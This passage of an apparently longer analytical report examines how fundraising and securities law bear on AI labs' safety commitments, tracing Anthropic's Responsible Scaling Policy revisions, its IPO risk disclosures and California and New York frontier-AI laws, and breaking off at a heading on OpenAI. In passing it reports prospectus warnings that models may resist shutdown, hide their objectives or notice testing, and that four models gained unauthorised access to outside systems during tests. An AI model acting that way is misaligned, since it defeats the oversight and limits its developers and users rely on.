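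Anthropic made a similar argument when it was much smaller. In 2023 it promised investors a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day, as Central Point News' *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* reports from documents obtained by TechCrunch. It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In autumn 2026 the lead was still passing between Anthropic and OpenAI, so the prediction had not held between those two, although it may yet prove right about everyone else. The tenfold promise is harder to judge because capability has no agreed unit, so an investor could never have shown that Anthropic missed it.

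Growth targets are easier to check than promises about capabilities, but missing one doesn't always end a lab's funding. ChatGPT's growth ran about seven months behind OpenAI's first projection, and Amazon still paid its investment in full. Microsoft gave up a contract built around AGI and remained a major shareholder. Both investors already had large sums in OpenAI and sold computing to it, so they had reasons to be patient that a new investor wouldn't share. Neither case shows whether investors would keep funding a lab that missed a target while running short of cash.

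### When the same claim triggers safeguards

A lab that reports a large jump in capability may find it easier to raise money. Under its safety framework, the same jump can require stronger security, restrictions on users or a later release. The lab therefore has reason to describe a model as a breakthrough to investors while concluding, in its safety assessment, that the model falls just short of a threshold. (Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has described pressure on the company's own threshold findings.)

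A lab can often truthfully say that a new model is much more capable and also that it is no more dangerous. The model may be far better than its predecessor at writing contracts and no more useful for making a biological weapon. The two claims are most likely to conflict in cyberattacks and automated AI research, where the skills customers pay for are close to the skills that make a model dangerous. For example, programmers and hackers both want a model that can find flaws in code.

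The conflict matters more when the safeguards are more burdensome for the lab. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and still released it, so it had little to gain from arguing that the model was weak. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra after warning that it might have reached the top cyberattack threshold, then told investors that the launch had sped up its growth. A frightening test result can even serve as advertising for a model's power. A lab would be more tempted to understate a capability if admitting it meant months of delay.

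Investors also don't always welcome evidence that a model is powerful. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said that "model misbehavior" raised the question of whether the labs could scale their businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. An investor with that concern would want to know about a model's dangerous abilities before investing.

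Anthropic warns investors, as well as safety researchers, about the risks of AI. In its prospectus, the company claims that its AI can transform every sector of the economy, and warns that advanced models could resist being shut down. It also tells investors that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which may go unnoticed until after release, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

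Readers disagree about how candid those warnings are. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) called the effort to warn investors remarkable. Thezvi thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. They can both be right, since a document can be alarming for a prospectus but mild for a company founded over fears about AI. Anthropic gave about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its draft to risks, or 31%, compared with about 14% in SpaceX's prospectus. But page counts are a poor measure of candour, because lawyers add risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits.

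In September 2026, Anthropic said publicly that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July, but the draft prospectus gave no figure. It described safety work only as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns. Lawyers may have written that passage before the company had the number. Either way, the prospectus omitted the figure but did not contradict it.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. That claim may have been accurate, but it would look much worse if OpenAI had been telling investors at the same time that GPT-4.1 put it ahead of its rivals. Pitches to private investors rarely become public.

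None of these examples shows a lab giving investors and safety reviewers contradictory accounts of one model. Proving that would take two documents from about the same time that discuss the same ability, one written to sell shares and the other to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. Listed companies must publish regular reports for shareholders, so a stock-market listing lets outsiders compare what Anthropic tells investors with the system cards for its future models. As long as OpenAI stays private, outsiders will mostly have to rely on leaks to learn what it tells investors.

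## Legal liability for what labs tell investors

Anthropic's founders control a majority of its votes, so an outside shareholder who feels misled can do little except sell or sue. Its public listing made suing much easier. OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so it won't face the same exposure until then at the earliest. Its private investors can already sue for fraud, but unlike people who buy shares in a public offering, they have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

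### Suing over a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Buyers can sue if the statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive, and they usually don't have to show that they read the prospectus. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. The company doesn't have this defense, so Anthropic could owe damages for an honest mistake about a safety test.

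The law limits damages to losses below the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic. If the prospectus contained a false statement, an investor who paid $83 and sold at the November low of $73.85 could claim $9.15 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened and sold at the same low would have lost $37.65 a share, but could also claim only $9.15. Claims for all 980 million shares would total about $9 billion. Anthropic could reduce that by proving that the price fell for other reasons, such as a slump in technology shares.

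### Forecasts and publicity

Listed companies have had a safe harbour for forward-looking statements since 1995. Investors who sue over a forecast that turned out wrong can't win damages if the company identified it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, because their investors have no history of public reports to judge a forecast by. Courts may still excuse a forecast in a prospectus if specific warnings accompany it, so a company's lawyers have a reason to write many of them.

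Anthropic therefore has more protection for a prediction it makes on an earnings call next year than for the same prediction in its prospectus. OpenAI can't use the safe harbour while it remains private.

The Securities Act also limits publicity. A company can't offer shares to the public before it files, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may treat an interview or speech that builds interest in the shares as an offer. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft prospectus, it gave no price or number of shares and cited Rule 135, which permits little more than a bare notice. Such a company can still publish ordinary factual information for its customers, so Anthropic could keep releasing models and system cards. Predictions about future models are riskier. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company listed,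 and Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for the interview's accuracy.

These rules restrain hype, but they can also discourage warnings, because an essay about how powerful AI will soon become may attract investors as well as alarm readers. Amodei published his September essay on pacing AI development while Anthropic's draft was with the SEC, so the rules don't stop a determined chief executive from speaking, though a more cautious one might have waited.

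### Vague boasts and statements of fact

Courts usually dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Two disasters in April 2010 led to lawsuits over which statements about safety count as puffery.

An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had reported accident rates better than the industry's. Investors sued, alleging that those rates were false, and in 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss the suit. She reasoned that even the general statements about safety could mislead when the company kept repeating them alongside specific figures. The case settled for $265 million, so no court decided whether Massey had committed fraud.

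The other disaster was the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. A federal judge in Texas dismissed claims based on BP's more general statements about safety, but allowed some claims based on its statements about how far it had carried out specific reforms. Investors alleged, for example, that BP had overstated the reach of a new safety system that didn't cover rigs it hired from contractors, including Deepwater Horizon.

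Investors who bought before the spill still couldn't sue as a class. An appeals court agreed in 2015 that their way of calculating losses couldn't separate investors who would have refused the extra risk from those who would have accepted it. Investors in an AI lab could face the same difficulty, because many of them buy shares knowing the technology is dangerous.

Both suits were for fraud, under a different law from Section 11, but courts distinguish boasts from facts in much the same way under both laws. The statements below are invented.

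| Statement in a prospectus | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | A vague boast that investors can't sue over |
| "We tested this model for ten weeks before release" | A fact, and false if the tests took one week |
| "We believe this model falls below our biological weapons threshold" | An opinion, which can mislead if the lab doesn't hold it or hides how little supports it |
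| "Our next model will automate most AI research" | A forecast without the safe harbour, though specific warnings may protect it |

The legal rule on opinions comes from the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in a case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A lab that reported a belief about a capability threshold after a rushed test might be in a similar position. This matters because many findings under a safety framework are opinions about whether a model's help is "significant".

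A safety framework is harder to classify. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code he promoted. The court treated the code as aspirational, not as a claim that everyone at the company obeyed it. Parts of a safety framework are also aspirational, but a passage listing the tests the lab runs before every release is more like BP's description of its safety system.

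The SEC has also brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a product that took drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help. Three months later, it accused the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company, of raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers were completing them by hand.

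The Nate case shows that staying private doesn't protect a company that lies to its investors. But all these companies allegedly overstated what their AI could do, and the truth was easy to establish once someone looked. None of the cases involved a lab that understated a model's dangers. Such a case would require the SEC to argue about what a test should have found.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

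Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's public filing, about twice the share in SpaceX's, according to page counts in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But she also counted 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, so a company can have a very long risk section even if its technology doesn't threaten human survival.

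The content of Anthropic's risk factors is more unusual. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company warned that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. SpaceX, which owns an AI lab, had listed under the same rules five months earlier, yet Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. The law evidently left the two companies a lot of choice about what to disclose, although AI is only one of SpaceX's businesses.

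Several of the warnings bear on safety frameworks. Anthropic had already said in its draft that models may notice they are being tested. It also told investors that models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". Faster AI-assisted research could leave too little time to evaluate new models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported that Anthropic might have to withdraw or retrain a model if it failed to detect one of the model's abilities before release.

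NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. The company also said it doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will work or that it will recognise every capability it should restrict. An investor who read these statements couldn't easily claim later that they took a finding under Anthropic's safety framework as proof that a model was harmless.

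Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to make its weights harder to steal, and warned that such measures could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This may be the postponement that Amodei announced eleven days after the listing. If so, omitting it from the prospectus could have given buyers grounds to sue, since Anthropic had told them that its revenue depends on new models. The warning lets Anthropic delay a model for safety with less fear of shareholder lawsuits. However, thezvi interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow the wider pace of development unless the rest of the industry does too.

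### Candour or a shield

Mills called the filing "unusually candid". The State of AI, a website covering the industry, argued that Anthropic previously had little to lose by talking about existential risk and could even benefit from it, but that its managers are legally liable for what they put in a prospectus.

That argument is only half right, because investors mostly sue when a company has left out a danger or played it down. Nobody is likely to sue Anthropic for warning of human extinction if it doesn't happen. A lawyer would therefore recommend including the warning whether or not the managers believed it.

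The warnings also protect a lab against claims that it misled investors. Suppose Anthropic releases a model that turns out to be dangerous and its shares fall by a third. Shareholders would have trouble arguing that the company hid this possibility, because it had told them that its tests might miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic would be protected even if it had made little effort to improve the tests, as long as it hadn't misrepresented that effort.

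But a company can't describe something as only a possibility when it already knows it has happened. In 2021 the same California appeals court allowed a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had discovered a flaw exposing users' data and then told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. This rule gives Anthropic a reason to report real incidents. Mills reported that Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had announced such break-ins before it filed, so the disclosure isn't strong evidence that the listing made it more open.

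The prospectus's warnings don't protect Anthropic against claims by people injured by a model, either. They never agreed to the prospectus and could even quote it in court as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen the harm. They might still go unpaid, since Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

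Some evidence suggests that telling investors about safety can change what a company does. After the Massey disaster, Congress required mining companies to include their mines' safety records in financial reports, even though the regulator already published them online. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, found that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% as a result. But mining companies report numbers that investors can compare from year to year, while Anthropic's warnings are mostly about what might happen. A table showing how long Anthropic tested each model would be closer to what the mining rule requires.

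Securities law seems to make labs more candid about dangers than about their efforts to prevent them. Anthropic, for example, left its spending on safety research out of its draft.

### What state law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are meant to protect the public, not shareholders, so they apply whether or not a lab is publicly traded. Both cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

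| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it |
| Material change | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Serious safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
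| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 requires a lab to publish a report on a new model by the day it releases the model, which would have ruled out the late model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Large developers must also regularly send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, which gives officials some view of decisions that outsiders can't see. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a lab is following its framework. Unlike a shareholder, the state's attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. A watchdog has already accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53.

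Neither law stops a lab from weakening its framework. The lab has to explain a material change, but no official has to approve it, and the explanation can be that competitors have weaker rules. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect eight weeks after SB 53, changed the company's commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53 would have given Anthropic until 26 March to justify a change like that, and the state would have had no power to reject it.

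Even that duty may not cover every promise a lab makes. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps it alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. California can clearly penalise the company for breaking the compliance framework. If a promise appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could argue that breaking it isn't a violation, although lying about it might be.

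The 2025 bill that the New York legislature originally passed was stronger. It would have forbidden a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the penalties.

The remaining fines are tiny for a large lab. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost Anthropic $3.75 billion of revenue, or about $41 million a day, which is $1 million about every 35 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a lab had broken the law could drive away customers.

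A listed lab faces a greater legal risk from its shareholders. If Anthropic's prospectus had falsely claimed that it was following its framework, and the truth brought the shares down to $82, a loss of one dollar each, buyers could claim up to $980 million. They would have no such claim if the price held up, even if the lab had skipped a test that mattered to everyone else. If Anthropic openly removed the test from its framework before skipping it, it could truthfully tell both shareholders and the state that it was following the framework.

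## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Anthropic has revised its safety framework eight times since publishing the first version in September 2023. Most of the changes were minor. The table lists the revisions that relaxed a duty the company would otherwise have had to meet, with the reasons Anthropic gave.

| Version | Old duty | New duty | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test improved models every three months | Test them every six months | Teams were testing often instead of thoroughly |
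| 2.1, March 2025 | Define safety level 4 by the time it reached level 3, and so on | Review all thresholds whenever it adopts stronger safeguards | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protect models from theft by most insiders | Protect them from unsophisticated insiders only | Theft by employees adds little to the dangers in question |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall short | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors | If careful labs stop alone, careless ones set the pace |

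### The first two years

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level of risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures for a level. Williams and Freund write that the only exception tied to competitors was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent.

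After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and reported several shortfalls. One round of tests finished three days late, a minor lapse. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. This was more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal in every case and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

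In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both reasons are fair, but arguments leave more room for judgement than fixed tests do, and Anthropic made those judgements itself.

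The same version widened the exception for competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model Anthropic launched with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to defining ASL-4 by then. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the launch that it had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. But according to its changelog, Anthropic removed the commitment in version 2.1, which took effect seven weeks before the launch.

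Anthropic later told Obsolete that its policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to the next level. It was meant to make the company work out its next set of rules before it urgently needed them. Without that promise, Anthropic could reach a dangerous level of capability before deciding what the level required.

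Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the launch of Opus 4, and changed the security standard that Anthropic was about to apply to that model. Among insiders, the earlier version had exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign government, from the threats Anthropic had to stop. Version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

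Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger at ASL-3 was that many people might get help with biological weapons from an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards, than from a stolen copy. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal a model. The standard also covered AI that could automate research, but Anthropic said the danger there was sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

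The argument is plausible for amateurs with a jailbreak but weaker for a stolen copy published online, which anyone could use without safeguards and Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The timing also raises the suspicion that the company's security didn't yet meet the older standard, though the changelog neither confirms nor rules this out. Anthropic published both revisions before the launch, so it complied with the policy in force, but it did so partly by making the policy easier to comply with.

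### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the framework "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards made the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Version 3.0 removed both that language and the general duty to pause.

Anthropic dropped two other demanding rules. It had planned for security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, roughly Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, but this became a recommendation to the whole industry. It also removed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would have reached once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

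Anthropic had been close to that threshold. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it removed the threshold.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, conclude that the rewrite weakened only the company's promises about future safeguards. But those promises covered the more capable models its investors were counting on.

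### How the new policy works

Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps the structure of version 3.0. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks every frontier lab should take.

For models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 safeguards and expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry. Its commitments for AI that can automate research are far from what it recommends. It recommends that a lab make a strong argument that even a hostile state couldn't misuse or steal its models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, regular checks on its models' behaviour and published reports, but it doesn't promise that these will be enough.

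Anthropic lists its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set out to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays for finding them. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027 and declared success in October 2026. That goal required real research. An easier one was to launch a set of security projects, which Anthropic could achieve simply by starting them. The goals aren't binding and Anthropic can change them, though it says it will try not to lower one just because it can't reach it.

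Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers several models, including some used only inside the company, and must explain whether their benefits justify their risks. Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August examines whether a model might secretly work against the company, and the report includes Claude's review of that assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve it.

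Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

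A close race against a careless competitor meets neither condition. Such a race is also when a delay would cost Anthropic's shareholders the most, because customers could switch to the competitor's model. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when the policy doesn't require it, but that leaves the decision to its managers.

### The threshold Anthropic has now met

Version 3.0 replaced the old research thresholds with a single, higher one. A model would reach it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that the rate of progress itself had to double. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a lab's effective scale grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A lab progressing twice as fast would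 reach 81-fold growth in one year.

In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if other sources of progress slowed to half their old pace and AI tools then doubled that pace. The tools would be making a huge difference, but overall progress would stay the same and might continue steadily instead of accelerating. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision made the threshold harder to reach while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

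But on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had reached the threshold, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

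Under version 2.2, a similar finding about a model would have required much stronger security, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it couldn't provide that security. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue its safety goals and publish its findings for at least one independent expert to review. It has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are demonstrably safe. Anthropic would struggle to show that it was clearly ahead, because the lead has passed back and forth between it and OpenAI.

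The declaration can be read as a success for the new policy, since Anthropic admitted something alarming just before the biggest share sale in its history, but it may also have appealed to investors. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accused the company of telling prospective investors that AI able to improve itself was its competitive advantage while warning the public about uncontrollable systems, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Investors who saw self-improving AI as an advantage would have taken the threshold as good news. Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to disclose the information.

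### Why Anthropic says it changed course

Anthropic's main explanation for version 3.0 is that it can't make AI safe alone. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In a TIME interview quoted by thezvi, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

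Anthropic changed the rule in advance because it expected competitors to force it to give up a pause it was about to make. It acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Regulation was also weaker than the company had hoped. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, admitted that the company had misjudged the political environment of 2026. The original plan was partly to show governments a rule they could impose on everyone. Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for it. Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), nine months after the rewrite.

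Anthropic also found that its thresholds were hard to measure. Its scientists couldn't agree with outsiders on how dangerous some models were, especially in biology, and couldn't say years in advance which safeguards a given ability would require. Anthropic's February statement about Opus 4.6 supports this, because it reflected badly on the old policy and came before Anthropic announced the rewrite.

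Karnofsky gave the explanation most relevant to investors in a personal post on the day of the release, where he described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. As Williams and Freund summarise the reasoning, reaching a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

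Karnofsky's account deserves to be taken seriously because it is embarrassing to his employer, casting doubt on its past findings that a model fell short of a threshold. But he was also arguing for a new policy, and the pressure was one of his reasons. It is also unclear from his phrase who applied the pressure. An investor might have, but a researcher who feared that a pause would hand the lead to a less careful lab could have felt it just as strongly.

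The pressure was probably weak for Opus 4 because its safeguards were ready. It would have been greatest at the thresholds that required safeguards Anthropic couldn't yet provide.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The critics base their case on both the old policy's text and what Anthropic's staff told people about it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. When someone complained online that the conditions for a pause were vague, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since maintained that he was describing what the conditions were, and never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't change them.

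Because of these assurances, some people took jobs at Anthropic, and others worried less about the company or argued for voluntary rules instead of laws. thezvi concludes that Anthropic now has no commitments, "only statements of intent", and that other labs and governments will find it harder to trust any lab's promises about the future.

Defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions and always contained an exception for competitors. Kaplan denied to TIME that the company had made a U-turn. But the old exception was much narrower. Even after Anthropic widened it in 2024, it applied only if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold first, and Anthropic's models would add little to the risk. Anthropic can now cross a threshold first and keep going, unless one of its two conditions for a delay applies.

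The better defence is that the old rule led to bad decisions. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, argued that precise thresholds with fixed consequences made the company concentrate on the wrong work and distorted its thinking about risk. If a team knows that the company must halt once a model crosses a threshold, it may look harder for reasons to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. If the consequences are milder, the team can report what it finds and argue separately about what to do.

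Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They reject using the exception because it would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. They prefer the open change to a promise they never expected Anthropic to keep. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or staff for safety work, which wouldn't have required it to stop while others continued.

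Habryka and Thomas disagreed less than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for making the promise. Thomas accepted much of that criticism. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement.

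People still disagree about whether a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken was nonetheless useful. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without setting off an alarm. Even a flawed threshold can force managers to stop and explain themselves, but Karnofsky's account suggests it can also lead them to avoid admitting they have crossed it.

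thezvi said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November doesn't clearly qualify, since it was short and the company's shares rose that day.

### Funding rounds and policy changes

The revisions line up with Anthropic's fundraising as follows.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Fundraising around that time |
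|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next safety level | $3.5 billion round announced four weeks earlier |
| 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the standard on insider theft | Next share sale announced in September |
| 24 February 2026 | Removed the commitment to pause | $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation announced 12 days earlier |
| 2 and 29 April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold and strengthened external review | Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $65 billion between them |
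| 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Round at a $900 billion valuation the same month |
| 8 July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again | Draft prospectus submitted the month before |

Five of the six revisions between March 2025 and May 2026 came in a month when Anthropic also announced a large new investment. It announced such investments in about six of those fifteen months, so chance alone would have produced two or three matches. But the dates aren't independent, because three of the five matches were follow-ups to version 3.0 during a spring when Anthropic was raising money almost constantly. The May 2025 revision, which came closest to a release, was the only one without a share sale in the same month.

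Thomas recalled that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 by January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Anthropic was therefore considering the idea before it raised any of the money in the table. The board approved it only shortly before publication, according to thezvi, so the fundraising could still have affected the timing or the final wording.

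Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies AI risk, thought it plausible that Anthropic had used its earlier commitments to attract safety-conscious investors, though he couldn't confirm it. Thomas declined to comment on internal fundraising. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, weakening the policy carried some financial risk, at least until Anthropic could raise money from investors who cared less about safety.

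No public contract links any of these revisions to an investment, and none of the people quoted here described an investor asking for one. Karnofsky's testimony establishes that there was pressure on Anthropic's findings, but he did not trace it to shareholders. Financial incentives could still have contributed to the revisions without any investor asking for them. If a pause had cost a tenth of Anthropic's value, the loss would have been about $6 billion at its March 2025 valuation and $38 billion at its February 2026 one. Employees owned some of the shares, so they would have borne part of that loss. Keeping the promise Anthropic made in 2023 had become very expensive, and competitors' progress had also increased what the company stood to lose by pausing.

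The fundraising records from the winter of 2025–26 could show whether investors played a more direct part. When investors bought shares in February 2026, the published policy still contained the commitment to pause. If Anthropic told them privately that it was about to drop the commitment, the company evidently thought they would care. Stronger evidence would be board papers that discussed the investors' reaction, or successive drafts showing that the commitment was removed after an investor asked what a pause would cost.

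## How the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed

Other labs besides Anthropic also loosened their safety frameworks. Critics say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group softened their promises to pause, although Google DeepMind and Meta's group can rely on a parent company's money. xAI, which raised billions from investors in 2025, wrote an unusually precise rule but made an exception to it within a week.

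### OpenAI's competitor clause

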